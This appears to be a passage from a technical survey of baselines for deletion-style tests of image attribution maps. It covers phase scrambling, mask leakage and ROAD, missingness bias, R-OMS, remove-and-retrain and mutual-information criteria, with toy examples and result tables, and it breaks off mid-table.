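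A network trained for the purpose can even rebuild some small images from their magnitudes. Uelwer and colleagues did this for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels and measured the results by structural similarity, where 1 means a perfect copy. Their best score on handwritten digits was 0.876, compared with 0.571 for a standard algorithm that uses no training data. On cursive Japanese characters, their best was 0.663. They counted shifted copies and copies rotated by 180° as correct, since these have the same magnitudes as the original.

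A fully phase-scrambled digit can therefore still contain enough information to reconstruct the digit, provided that the code's later steps preserve the magnitudes. However, the networks had trained on the same kind of image, and a large colour photograph is much harder to reconstruct. An ordinary classifier has also not been trained for this kind of reconstruction, so the average colour, the contrast and the direction of the stripes are more plausible sources of class evidence.

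### Symmetry and the real part

Shuffling the whole array of phases breaks the mirrored pairs, so the inverse transform returns complex numbers. Uelwer and colleagues avoid this by drawing random phases that respect the symmetry. A common shortcut is to ignore the symmetry and keep only the real part, but this changes the magnitudes that phase scrambling is meant to preserve.

Suppose the two members of a pair have magnitude m and end up with unrelated phases a and b. Taking the real part turns the magnitude into

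m × |cos((a + b)/2)|

The waves keep 0.64 of their original magnitude on average, and some nearly vanish. The contrast energy falls by half, which reduces a standard deviation of 0.25 to about 0.18. The average brightness can change even more. Its coefficient normally has a phase of zero, and any other phase c multiplies the average by cos(c). A photograph with a mean of 0.45 can end up with any mean between −0.45 and 0.45, so two draws from the same photograph may differ as much as black and grey.

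The shortcut does less damage in magnitude scrambling. The phases still mirror each other, so taking the real part averages the two magnitudes in each pair and leaves the phases unchanged. This makes the magnitudes more even, so the phase-only picture accounts for about half of the contrast energy instead of a third, and the original outlines are easier to see.

### Clipping and colour channels

Even correct phase scrambling produces some pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1. If the values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, about 3.6% fall below 0 and 1.4% above 1. Clipping these values changes the spectrum slightly. Rescaling the image to fit the range avoids clipping but reduces contrast, by an amount that depends on the most extreme pixel in each random draw of phases.

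For colour images, the code can scramble each channel separately or use the same rearrangement for all three. Separate scrambling misaligns the channels, so even a grey photograph turns into coloured blotches. Using the same rearrangement keeps it grey. To preserve the relationship between channels exactly in a colour photograph, the code can draw a random angle for each wave and add it to that wave's phase in all three channels, instead of permuting the existing phases. In magnitude scrambling, separate permutations can send each channel's brightness term to a different wave, which produces red, green and blue stripes in three directions.

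The transform also treats opposite sides of the image as neighbours. If a photograph has a bright sky at the top and dark ground at the bottom, the jump in brightness between the top and bottom borders counts as a strong horizontal edge. Phase scrambling spreads the waves of this edge across the fill as horizontal streaks, although the photograph may contain no such edge.

### Pasting the fill into part of an image

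The evaluator preserves the power spectrum only by using the whole scrambled image. During Deletion, the code copies only the replacement pixels from that image, and a small piece of it does not have the same spectrum as the whole.

For example, a square 28 pixels wide is one-eighth the width of a 224-pixel photograph. Waves with fewer than eight cycles across the photograph are longer than the square, so inside it they look like a flat shade or a gentle gradient. If magnitudes fall in inverse proportion to frequency, these waves hold about half of the contrast energy. The fill in the square therefore has less contrast than the photograph as a whole, and its average shade depends on where the blobs lie.

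The fill also doesn't match the texture it replaces. Random phases spread each wave's energy evenly over the image, so every region gets roughly the average texture of the whole photograph. In a picture of a furry animal against a clear sky, the fill is smoother than the fur but rougher than the sky. Deletion then removes some detail from the animal and adds detail to the sky, and either change could lower the class score.

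Scrambling only the removed region would preserve that region's spectrum, but the standard transform needs a rectangle and the removed pixels are often scattered. An evaluator could scramble the image in separate windows, as Coggan and colleagues did. The fill would match the local texture better but also keep the rough layout of light and dark. Picard and colleagues designed a baseline that uses the dataset's average magnitudes instead of each image's own and adjusts only the phases to suit the model.

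## What the shape of the removed region reveals under any baseline

None of the eleven baselines reliably hides where the replacement happened. A phase-scrambled fill, for example, keeps much of a photograph's texture, but the edges of the original objects still stop abruptly where the fill begins. If an attribution map ranks the pixels of a goldfinch highest, Deletion soon replaces the bird with a patch of black, grey or static that still has the bird's shape.

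The outline of the removed region can help a classifier identify the correct class or push it towards one unrelated to the photograph. The best-known measurements of both effects date from 2022 and used networks that were already old. Newer work has partly corrected them.

### How the mask adds class information

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed how the shape of the mask can carry information about the class into the altered image, which they call class information leakage. They analyze tests that train a new classifier on altered images and record its accuracy, because a new classifier can learn to use the mask's outline.

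Let C be the class, M the mask and z the altered image. The mutual information I(C; z) is the number of bits by which seeing z reduces the uncertainty about C. With two equally likely classes, it ranges from 0 bits, when z gives no information about the class, to 1 bit, when z determines it. Rong and colleagues use mutual information as a stand-in for accuracy because the value of one limits the possible values of the other. In the two-class case, for instance, if the mutual information is 0.5 bits, the best possible classifier is right between 75% and 89% of the time.

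The image and the mask together provide a fixed amount of information about the class, which can be added up in either order. Starting with the mask gives I(C; M) + I(C; z | M), and starting with the image gives I(C; z) + I(C; M | z). The two sums are equal, so

I(C; z) = I(C; z | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | z)

- The evaluation outcome, I(C; z), is everything the altered image reveals about the class. It determines the accuracy that a new classifier can reach.
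- The feature information, I(C; z | M), is what the image adds for someone who already knows the mask. This is the quantity that the test is meant to measure.
- The mask information, I(C; M), is what the mask reveals about the class by itself.
- The mitigator, I(C; M | z), is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the image.

The mitigator cancels some or all of the mask information only if the mask is hard to read from the image. Suppose an evaluator fills part of the four-by-four example patch, whose pixels are all 0.9 or 0.1, with grey of 0.5. Every 0.5 must then be a replaced pixel, so anyone who sees the image knows the mask. Being given the mask as well adds nothing, so the mitigator is zero and all of the mask information counts towards the outcome.

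Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution map marks the object, so the evaluator removes pixels on the left for one class and on the right for the other. If the removal takes away the whole object and the background gives no clue, the terms have these values in bits:

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best possible accuracy |
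|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Undetectable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The map is equally good in both rows. But with a recognisable fill, the new classifier can identify the class just from which side is filled, so its accuracy doesn't drop and the map looks worthless.

Leakage can also make a bad map look good. A map could rank the top of the image lowest for one class and the bottom lowest for the other, wherever the object is. When the evaluator removes the least important pixels first, a good map should keep accuracy high for as long as possible. This map does so perfectly, because the position of the filled strip reveals the class.

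### A classifier that sees only masks

Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone to find out how much class information real masks contain. Each mask showed which pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph an attribution method had ranked highest, but none of their colours. They tested two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and three variants of each that combine maps from several noisy copies of the image. With masks from the SmoothGrad variant of Integrated Gradients, which averages those maps, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

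To test whether the mask could be recovered from an altered image, a small network with three convolutional layers was trained to label each pixel as original or replaced. When the fill was the dataset's mean colour, the network made almost no errors, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

The accuracy of newly trained classifiers fits this account. With SmoothGrad masks and a mean-colour fill, accuracy stayed at about 75% whether the evaluator removed 10% or 50% of the top-ranked pixels. Some of that accuracy must come from the remaining pixels, so the mask does not explain all of it.

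An ordinary Deletion test uses the original classifier, which was not trained to classify masks. The 80% therefore indicates how much class information the outlines contain, not how much they raise an ordinary Deletion score. A classifier trained on photographs may still recognise a bird from its silhouette, but this experiment did not measure that.

### Noisy linear imputation and ROAD

Rong and colleagues' remedy is to make the replaced pixels harder to spot. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so their method, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours:

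missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1. If some of the neighbours are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so the software solves them together. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network cannot recognise replaced pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

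Removing the four inner pixels of the example patch gives the following results, shown before the noise:

```
Grey of 0.5                Linear imputation
0.9  0.9  0.1  0.1         0.9  0.9   0.1   0.1
0.9  0.5  0.5  0.1         0.9  0.65  0.35  0.1
0.9  0.5  0.5  0.1         0.9  0.65  0.35  0.1
0.9  0.9  0.1  0.1         0.9  0.9   0.1   0.1
```

The imputed pixels blend in better because they continue the edge in a softened form.

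The full procedure, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), uses this fill with the original classifier. Rong and colleagues assessed it by checking whether different versions of the test ranked the eight attribution methods in the same order. One version removed the most important pixels first, as Deletion does, and another removed the least important first, which produces the same kind of images as Insertion but in reverse order. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

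| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, newly trained classifiers | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, original classifier | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| New against original classifiers, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| New against original classifiers, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

For example, when the fill was the mean colour, the SmoothGrad variant of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four versions in one removal order and first in the other. With noisy linear imputation, it ranked first in both. Newly trained and original classifiers also gave similar rankings with this imputation, so Rong and colleagues concluded that evaluators could skip the training. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

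ROAD is still used, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, which applies it to three ImageNet classifiers as a check against leakage. With the most important pixels removed first, the paper's method and a competitor, BIG, differed by only about 0.001 to 0.003 on two of the classifiers. The standard deviation between random seeds was up to 0.003, so those two results hardly separate the methods.

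### What the remedy leaves in place

Noisy linear imputation makes the mask harder to recover from the image, but it does not change the mask, which contains as much class information as before. The small network that looked for replaced pixels made many more errors with this fill than with the mean colour, but fewer than if the fill had been undetectable.

The fill should work best for scattered pixels. In a large solid region, most missing pixels have only other missing pixels as neighbours, so the equations produce a smooth blend of the colours around the border. The added noise gives this blend an even grain. In a detailed photograph, a person could probably still see the region's outline.

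Linear imputation also carries information from the surrounding pixels into the removed region. When the four inner pixels are replaced, the toy classifier's score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 with grey but only to 0.68 with linear imputation, because the fill partly rebuilds the edge. The same effect may have occurred on CIFAR-10. When the 90% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad were replaced, the original classifier was right 24.6% of the time with the noisy linear fill but only 10.9% with the mean colour, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

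Results were less encouraging on Food-101, a set of high-resolution photographs of dishes. Agreement between the two removal orders rose from −0.26 to 0.26 with newly trained classifiers, but fell from 0.32 to −0.03 with the original classifier, which ROAD uses. Rong and colleagues note that the curves for different attribution methods were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking.

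Leakage may also explain less of the disagreement than the CIFAR-10 correlations suggest. Rong and colleagues also tried a generative network, whose fills were harder to detect than those of linear imputation. If visible masks were the main problem, agreement between the removal orders should have improved further, but it was 0.32 with new classifiers and −0.07 with the original one, both well below the results for linear imputation. The generative network sometimes invented features, such as new patterns on a dog's body, which may have lowered the agreement.

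Higher agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is correct, either. An attribution method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels but poor at finding the most important ones, so Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement between the two orders may not be desirable.

### When the outline suggests the wrong class

Jain and colleagues studied the other effect, the missingness bias described in the section on noise. Their ResNet-50 often predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton" for photographs with blacked-out patches. These mistakes make some sense, since a photograph with black squares scattered over a grid looks a little like a crossword.

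Jain and colleagues removed patches in random order, from most to least salient, and from least to most salient, judging salience by a gradient map. The ResNet-50 quickly changed its predictions in all three cases, even though the least salient patches usually show background. In one example, it classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

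Filling the removed region with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image, or per-pixel noise gave nearly the same results as black. Only a blurred fill reduced the bias, and it left many of the images roughly recognisable.

The bias also appeared when Jain and colleagues blacked out irregular regions that followed the contours in the photograph instead of squares. It persisted with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, though it was weaker for very large ones. ResNet-18, Inception V3 and VGG-16 behaved similarly.

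Missingness bias can make a test of attribution maps useless. Jain and colleagues ranked patches with LIME, which hides random sets of patches to estimate how much each one contributes to the class score. They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often a ResNet-50 changed its prediction. LIME maps made for that ResNet-50 did no better than random maps or maps made for a different network. The replacement itself was disrupting the predictions, so the choice of which patches to remove first mattered little.

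Not every Deletion test on a ResNet-50 fails this way. The 2026 experiment by Danese and colleagues ranked individual pixels, and in it PartitionSHAP clearly beat a random map. The severity of the bias probably depends on the fill, the shape of the regions and the network's training, so an evaluator should always include a random map for comparison.

### Dropping a transformer's tokens

Jain and colleagues' remedy was to drop the removed patches' tokens from the input to a vision transformer. Each remaining token still includes the original position of its patch.

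With half the patches missing, the transformer's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the ImageNet classes. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. The flatworm, for example, was classified as a flatworm or a sea slug. The test of LIME maps also worked again, since removing the patches ranked highest by the transformer's own map changed its predictions faster than removing those ranked highest by any other map.

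Much of this improvement came from the choice of network. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer without dropping any tokens, the bias was already far weaker than in the ResNet-50. Dropping the tokens reduced it further.

Token dropping can still leak class information, because the surviving tokens keep their positions and the gaps show exactly which patches are missing. In Rong and colleagues' terms, the mitigator is zero, as it is with a recognisable colour. A transformer trained on such lists of tokens could learn to tell left from right by the gaps alone. Ordinary training does not reward this, so the leak matters mainly for tests that train a new model.

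Because a transformer can only drop whole patches, Jain and colleagues dropped every patch that an irregular region touched. This removed slightly more of the image for the transformer than for the ResNet-50.

### What newer work has corrected

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that vision transformers can also have substantial missingness bias. They trained a ViT-B16, a larger transformer than Jain and colleagues used, on medical images and blacked out random patches. On brain scans, the model's predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible.

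Their measure compares how often the model predicts each class before and after the replacement. If pᵢ is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class i, and qᵢ is the share of altered images, then

missingness bias = Σ qᵢ × log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The bias is zero if the shares stay the same. If the model first predicts each of two classes half the time, a bias of 0.17 (with natural logarithms) means that one class now receives about 78% of the predictions.

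The table gives average results for chest X-rays from the published paper. The figures for brain scans come from the version of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* submitted for review in 2025.

| Treatment of the removed patches | Brain scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.118 | 0.170 |
| Dataset's mean colour | 0.151 | 0.097 |
| Hidden from the transformer's attention | 0.140 | 0.150 |
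| Black, after further training on such images | 0.0007 | 0.027 |
| Black, with a linear correction of the logits | 0.0074 | 0.0088 |

Hiding patches from the attention layers should have the same effect as dropping their tokens, but it reduced missingness bias only slightly on X-rays and increased it on brain scans. These results contradict the idea that token dropping removes the bias in general. Replacing black with the mean colour also reduced the bias on one dataset and increased it on the other.

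Part of the measured shift may be legitimate, though. If the replacement covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable prediction for what remains, but the measure counts it as bias. Sridhar and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting that the shift persisted when they spared the central patches, where tumours are most likely. The measure can also miss errors, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

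The linear correction, called MCal, leaves the model unchanged. It multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each class's logit, with both fitted so that the corrected prediction for an altered image matches the original prediction for the intact one. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of removed patches. Fitting took at most five seconds in the runs they timed and did not reduce the model's accuracy.

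MCal's success suggests that much of the bias is a regular distortion of the final scores. The correction may be harder to apply to ImageNet, because a thousand classes would require about a million numbers per correction, compared with 20 for the four classes of brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler matrix when there are many classes. They also fitted the corrections on randomly removed patches, whereas Deletion removes patches in order of importance, often as connected shapes. An evaluator would need to check that a correction still works when patches are removed this way.

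Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for the kinds of altered images that explanation methods use. In versions of Deletion that average class probabilities, a drop in probability may therefore partly reflect poor calibration.

### Which baselines blend in

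A sudden change in brightness at its border can reveal a replaced region. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10. At that correlation, adjacent pixels in an intact grey photograph with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the values used earlier for Fourier scrambling, differ by about 0.09 on average. The table shows the estimated difference between an original pixel and an adjacent replaced one, assuming that brightness follows a bell curve.

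| Baseline | Average step at the border | What gives the region away | Where it blends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (black) | 0.45 | Flat black | Deep shadow and the black margins of scans |
| Random colour | 0.31 | One flat colour | Only where the colour happens to match |
| Dataset mean or median | 0.20 or more | Flat grey | Smooth grey surfaces |
| Image mean | 0.20 | One flat colour | Areas close to the photograph's average colour |
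| Uniform noise | 0.31 | Static | Almost nowhere |
| Normal noise, unclipped | 0.90 | Static with impossible pixel values | Nowhere |
| Permutation | 0.28 | Speckle in the photograph's own colours | Images with little variation in colour |
| Local permutation | 0.09 to 0.28 | Ragged edges and scrambled detail | Smooth areas, especially with small windows |
| Magnitude scrambling | Up to 0.28 | Grain, or stripes if the brightness term moves | Some fine, grainy textures |
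| Phase scrambling | 0.28 | Interrupted edges and blotches | Uniform textures such as gravel |

The figure for magnitude scrambling assumes that the average-brightness term is left unchanged. For the dataset mean and median, the figure of 0.20 applies when the fill matches the photograph's own average, and the step grows as the difference between the two increases.

The image mean has one of the smallest steps in the table, but a region filled with it is still easy to detect because its values are exactly equal, while camera images almost always vary slightly from pixel to pixel. Even isolated pixels can stand out if they all have the same unusual colour. Rong and colleagues' detector found the mean colour almost perfectly with only three layers. They did not test it on noise, permutation or Fourier fills, so the table doesn't show how easily a network would detect those.

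Local permutation and phase scrambling are the most likely to blend in, but mainly in areas such as clear sky or gravel, where they change little that matters. A single colour has the same problem because it blends in only where it matches the content.

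## Measuring how much information a baseline removes

A replaced region can blend in because its content has barely changed, so an evaluator also needs to measure how much information the baseline removes. There are five criteria for this in the literature: the fall in the logits, the whole-image test, the R-OMS score, remove and retrain, and mutual information. They often disagree about the same baseline. For example, a steep fall in the network's output counts in a baseline's favour under one criterion and against it under another.

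### The fall in the logits

Picard and colleagues measure how far the network's logits fall as the baseline replaces an image step by step. They reason that content the network recognises raises the logit of some class, so an image that has lost its content should produce low logits. They measure the logits during Deletion and Insertion, and again once the baseline has replaced the whole image. Lower logits on average over the dataset count as better removal.

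They call this quantity the "energy" of the logits in one place and the mean logit in another. Both can fall while the predictions stay the same. Suppose the logits for three classes are 10, 2 and 0 before the replacement and 8, 0 and −2 after it. Their mean drops from 4 to 2, and the sum of their squares, a common definition of energy, drops from 104 to 68. The class probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting the mean logit from the tested class's logit avoids this problem. For the first class, the result is 6 both before and after the replacement.

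The order of replacement also affects the measurement. If an attribution map determines which pixels are replaced first, a steep fall may reflect a good map rather than a thorough baseline. Replacing pixels in random order removes the map's influence.

### The whole-image test

An evaluator can test a baseline by feeding a network an image made only of that baseline and checking how evenly the predicted probability is spread across classes. An image with no class information should produce an even spread, which is 0.1% per class for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Picard and colleagues list a ResNet50V2's five most probable classes for eight of their eleven baselines. They report confident predictions for "most" of these baselines in the main text and for "some" in the appendix.

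A network usually can't give every class exactly the same probability, because its last layer adds a learned constant to each logit. Even if the previous layer output only zeros, the network would slightly favour some classes. The probabilities that these constants alone produce are therefore a fairer standard than 0.1% for every class.

A confident prediction also doesn't show whether the evidence came from the photograph or the fill. A zero baseline turns every photograph into the same flat image, so the evidence can't come from the photograph. With a fill that depends on the image, such as phase scrambling, the evaluator needs to test many photographs. If the network predicts the same few classes whatever the original showed, it is responding to the type of fill. If it predicts the original class more often than chance, some of the photograph's class evidence has survived.

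An even spread of class probabilities is only limited evidence that a baseline removes information, because a network can produce one for a picture that a person would still recognise, such as a blurred photograph. The result also applies only when the baseline replaces the whole image, not when it fills patches of a photograph.

### The R-OMS score

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) use software that divides an image into regions, replaces them one at a time in random order and averages the probability of the image's original class over the steps. The average of this value over many random orders and images is the R-OMS (Reference-Out-of-Model-Scope) score. A random attribution map would get the same score on a Deletion test with the same regions and baseline.

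Blücher and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the network's outputs on the altered images are reliable, despite the score's name. They track the probability of the original class because the highest probability of any class can be misleading. As black squares cover more of a photograph, a network may classify it as a checkerboard with increasing confidence, so the highest probability rises while that of the original class keeps falling.

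Blücher and colleagues compared five fills: the dataset's mean colour, a single colour drawn from the photograph, content from a random training photograph, and two kinds of inpainting. Inpainting with a diffusion model, which generates plausible content from the surrounding pixels, consistently scored highest. Content from other photographs scored low, even though it came from real images. They suggest that this content disrupted the network's predictions because it contradicted the rest of the picture.

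The table shows how much each choice changed the score on average.

| What varied | Spread in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
| Shape of the regions | 0.037 |

The choice of baseline matters most here, but these figures depend on the alternatives tested. The baselines varied widely, from a flat colour to a diffusion model. The figure for the network comes from five settings, of which only one used the mean colour and the other four used inpainting or content from training photographs.

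For flat colours, the network may matter much more than 0.055 suggests. Blücher and colleagues tested two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training. Filling regions with the mean colour quickly lowered the standard network's confidence in the original class. The other network, from the `timm` software library, stayed confident even when the fill covered much of the image. It was trained with heavier augmentation (more random alterations to the training images), and Blücher and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ignore flat patches. An R-OMS score therefore depends on the network as well as the baseline.

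The number of regions also affects different fills in opposite ways. Flat colours and content from other photographs scored higher with a few large regions, because many small ones caused more missingness bias. Inpainting scored higher with small regions, because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. Regions shaped like objects raised the scores of the three simpler fills, possibly because their outlines revealed the class.

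A high R-OMS score can also mean that the baseline removed very little. Local permutation with two-by-two windows that line up with the edge leaves the example patch unchanged. The toy classifier, which subtracts the right half's average from the left half's, therefore keeps its score of 0.8 throughout. With a grey fill applied in random order, the score averages 0.375. Treating these averages as R-OMS scores would make the permutation look far more reliable than the grey fill.

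Inpainting raises the same concern, because it can restore the evidence that the evaluator meant to remove. Blücher and colleagues compared diffusion inpainting on a vision transformer with dropping the tokens of the removed regions, which adds no content. The two methods scored about the same, and the network's internal features for the remaining regions were also similar. This makes it less likely that restored content explains inpainting's high average score, though it could still explain high scores on individual images.

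### Two readings of a fast fall

A fast drop in a network's output indicates effective removal under the logit criterion but an unreliable baseline under R-OMS. Both readings are possible because a replacement removes the evidence in the replaced region and can also disrupt how the network processes the rest of the image. Either effect can lower the output, and the output reflects both combined.

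A small change to the toy classifier shows how they can mix. Suppose it subtracts an extra 0.5 from the score whenever the patch contains a pixel of exactly 0, a crude imitation of a network that reacts to black squares. Replacing one pixel with grey lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.75, while replacing a random pixel with black lowers it to 0.25 on average. Fifteen of the sixteen original pixels remain in both cases, so the larger fall with black doesn't mean black removed more of the patch.

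With an ideal baseline, the score would fall only as fast as the evidence is removed, and the network's output would favor no class once the whole image has been replaced. The speed of the fall isn't enough to tell whether a baseline meets this standard, but several other kinds of evidence can help.

One check is to replace regions that should hardly matter. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the least salient patches first, the predictions changed, and lost evidence is an unlikely explanation. The check is less conclusive when the network relies on the background, as the husky classifier relies on snow.

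Jain and colleagues also trained networks on images with half of the patches missing at random. When they removed patches, a ResNet trained this way changed its predictions far less often than the standard one. A vision transformer that dropped the missing tokens behaved much the same with or without this training. Many of the standard ResNet's changed predictions therefore did not come from the loss of content.

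In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), blacking out random 16-by-16-pixel squares lowered accuracy faster than blacking out the most salient regions first. This is further evidence that lost content is not the main cause of the drop, because removing the salient regions should then have lowered accuracy faster. The paper's explanation is that salient regions tend to form one connected area, which looks less like a maze or a crossword than scattered squares do.

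Lost content can still lower the output. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared attribution methods against a random order of removal, using both zeros and noise as fills. It attributes the fall in output to both the lost pixel information and the unfamiliar appearance of the altered images. The logit criterion is most reliable for a network that is robust to the fill, such as the `timm` ResNet-50 with mean-coloured regions.

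### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. In their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), they replace the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour. They then train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy, averaged over five training runs. If the new networks still classify the images well, the altered images must still contain information about the class.

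The difference that retraining makes can be very large. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet-50s on them:

| Network | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on intact images | Intact | 76.68% |
| Trained on intact images | 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| Trained on altered images | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

Retraining recovered about 63 of the 76 percentage points that the ordinary network lost, so the altered images still contained plenty of class information that the ordinary network failed to use. But this doesn't prove that disruption caused all 63 points of the loss, because the new networks learned to classify scattered dots from more than a million altered photographs and may rely on cues that the original network never used.

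An artificial dataset in the same paper shows this difference between the information available and the information a model uses. It has 16 features, only four of which contain the signal that determines the class. When the other 12 were removed first, the original linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until removal reached the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues present this as a success for retraining.

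However, all 16 features also share a noise term. A linear model can estimate that noise from the 12 features without the signal and subtract it from the other four. The original model may therefore have depended on features that a retrained model could do without. Retraining measures what a new model can learn from the altered data, which can differ from what the original model used.

High retrained accuracy proves that class information remains, but accuracy can also be low when the information is still there. For example, Ivan's fixed shuffle of CIFAR-10 photographs sharply lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network trained on the shuffled photographs, even though the shuffle was reversible and so destroyed no information.

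A network trained on partly replaced images can learn from the surviving pixels and the outline of the mask as well as from the fill. To measure the information in the fill alone, an evaluator can train a network on images that the baseline has replaced completely. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the fill.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the replacement reveals about the original, without involving a classifier. Its definition starts from entropy, the average number of bits someone gains by learning the value of an uncertain quantity X:

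H(X) = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

If X is the original content and R its replacement, the mutual information is

I(X; R) = H(X) − H(X | R)

where H(X | R) is the uncertainty about the original that remains after seeing the replacement. A constant colour or independent noise leaves all of the uncertainty in place, so the mutual information is zero.

A row of four pixels is small enough that we can calculate its information exactly. If each pixel is independently 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, there are 16 possible rows and the original contains 4 bits. The table shows how many of those bits remain when the baseline replaces the whole row.

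| Replacement | What it reveals | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or another fixed colour | Nothing | 0 bits |
| Independent noise | Nothing | 0 bits |
| Image mean | The number of bright pixels | 2.03 bits |
| Global permutation | The number of bright pixels | 2.03 bits |
| Phase scrambling with new random phases | The Fourier magnitudes | 2.38 bits |
| Local permutation within pairs | The number of bright pixels in each pair | 3 bits |
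| Photographic negative | Every pixel | 4 bits |

The image mean and global permutation reveal the same amount here, although one produces a flat colour and the other a random pattern. In a real photograph, global permutation reveals more than the mean, because many different sets of colours have the same average. Phase scrambling also reveals whether two bright pixels are next to each other, counting the two ends of the row as neighbours, but not where in the row they are.

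Mutual information includes details unrelated to the class. For example, a fill could reveal a photograph's exact average brightness without helping any network tell a goldfinch from a whale. A fill with zero mutual information may still fail the whole-image test.

Nobody can calculate this quantity exactly for photographs, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible photograph. But *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) uses information about the class to bound accuracy, and the same relationship lets us use accuracy to bound that information.

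Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, calculates the least information about the class that a given accuracy requires. For K equally common classes and an error rate e, it gives

I(C; z) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e × log₂(K − 1)

where C is the class, z the altered image and h(e) the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability e. Hooker and colleagues' retrained networks had an error rate of 36.47% on 1,000 classes. Their altered images must therefore have contained at least 5.4 bits about the class, out of a possible 10. The mean colour supplied none of this by itself. All of it came from the surviving pixels and their positions.

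### What "efficient" removal can mean

Researchers sometimes call a baseline efficient if it removes a lot of information, which can mean a lot per pixel replaced or a lot per unit of added unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity is how far the altered image is from the training images in the network's internal features.

The two ratios can rank baselines in opposite orders. Suppose replacing 1,000 pixels with baseline A lowers the tested logit by 6 and adds 0.3 to the unfamiliarity score, while replacing the same pixels with baseline B lowers the logit by 4 and adds 0.1. A removes more per pixel (0.006, against 0.004 for B), but B removes more per unit of added unfamiliarity (40, against 20 for A). Picard and colleagues use "efficient" mainly in the per-pixel sense when they report that efficient baselines make images unfamiliar faster.

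Removal per pixel depends heavily on the arrangement of the pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed pixels from photographs of 200 bird species, either at random positions or in a single random rectangle. They then trained new ResNet-50s on the altered photographs:

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
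| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Covering 30% of the bird image with a rectangle did more damage than covering 90% of it with scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the pixels left visible between the scattered ones still show most of the bird, whereas a rectangle can cover all of it.

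The same effect can distort comparisons between attribution maps. Song and colleagues smoothed maps with a Gaussian filter, which cannot add information about the model but makes the removed pixels clump together. Retrained accuracy was lower with the smoothed map in 76 of 81 comparisons. Under ROAR, lower accuracy indicates a better map. An evaluator comparing how much information baselines remove per pixel should therefore use the same masks for each baseline.

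Removal per unit of unfamiliarity can be very large even if the baseline removed almost nothing, because the denominator is close to zero when a replacement barely changes the unfamiliarity score. Reporting the two quantities separately is safer.

### Zero and phase scrambling under all five criteria

The table shows how the criteria apply to the zero baseline and to phase scrambling that draws new random phases and keeps the average brightness. It uses the toy classifier and the four-pixel row wherever they give exact answers.

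| Criterion | Zero | Phase scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the logits | The toy score falls from 0.8 to 0 | The toy score falls to 0 on average, but a single draw can give anything from −0.8 to 0.8 |
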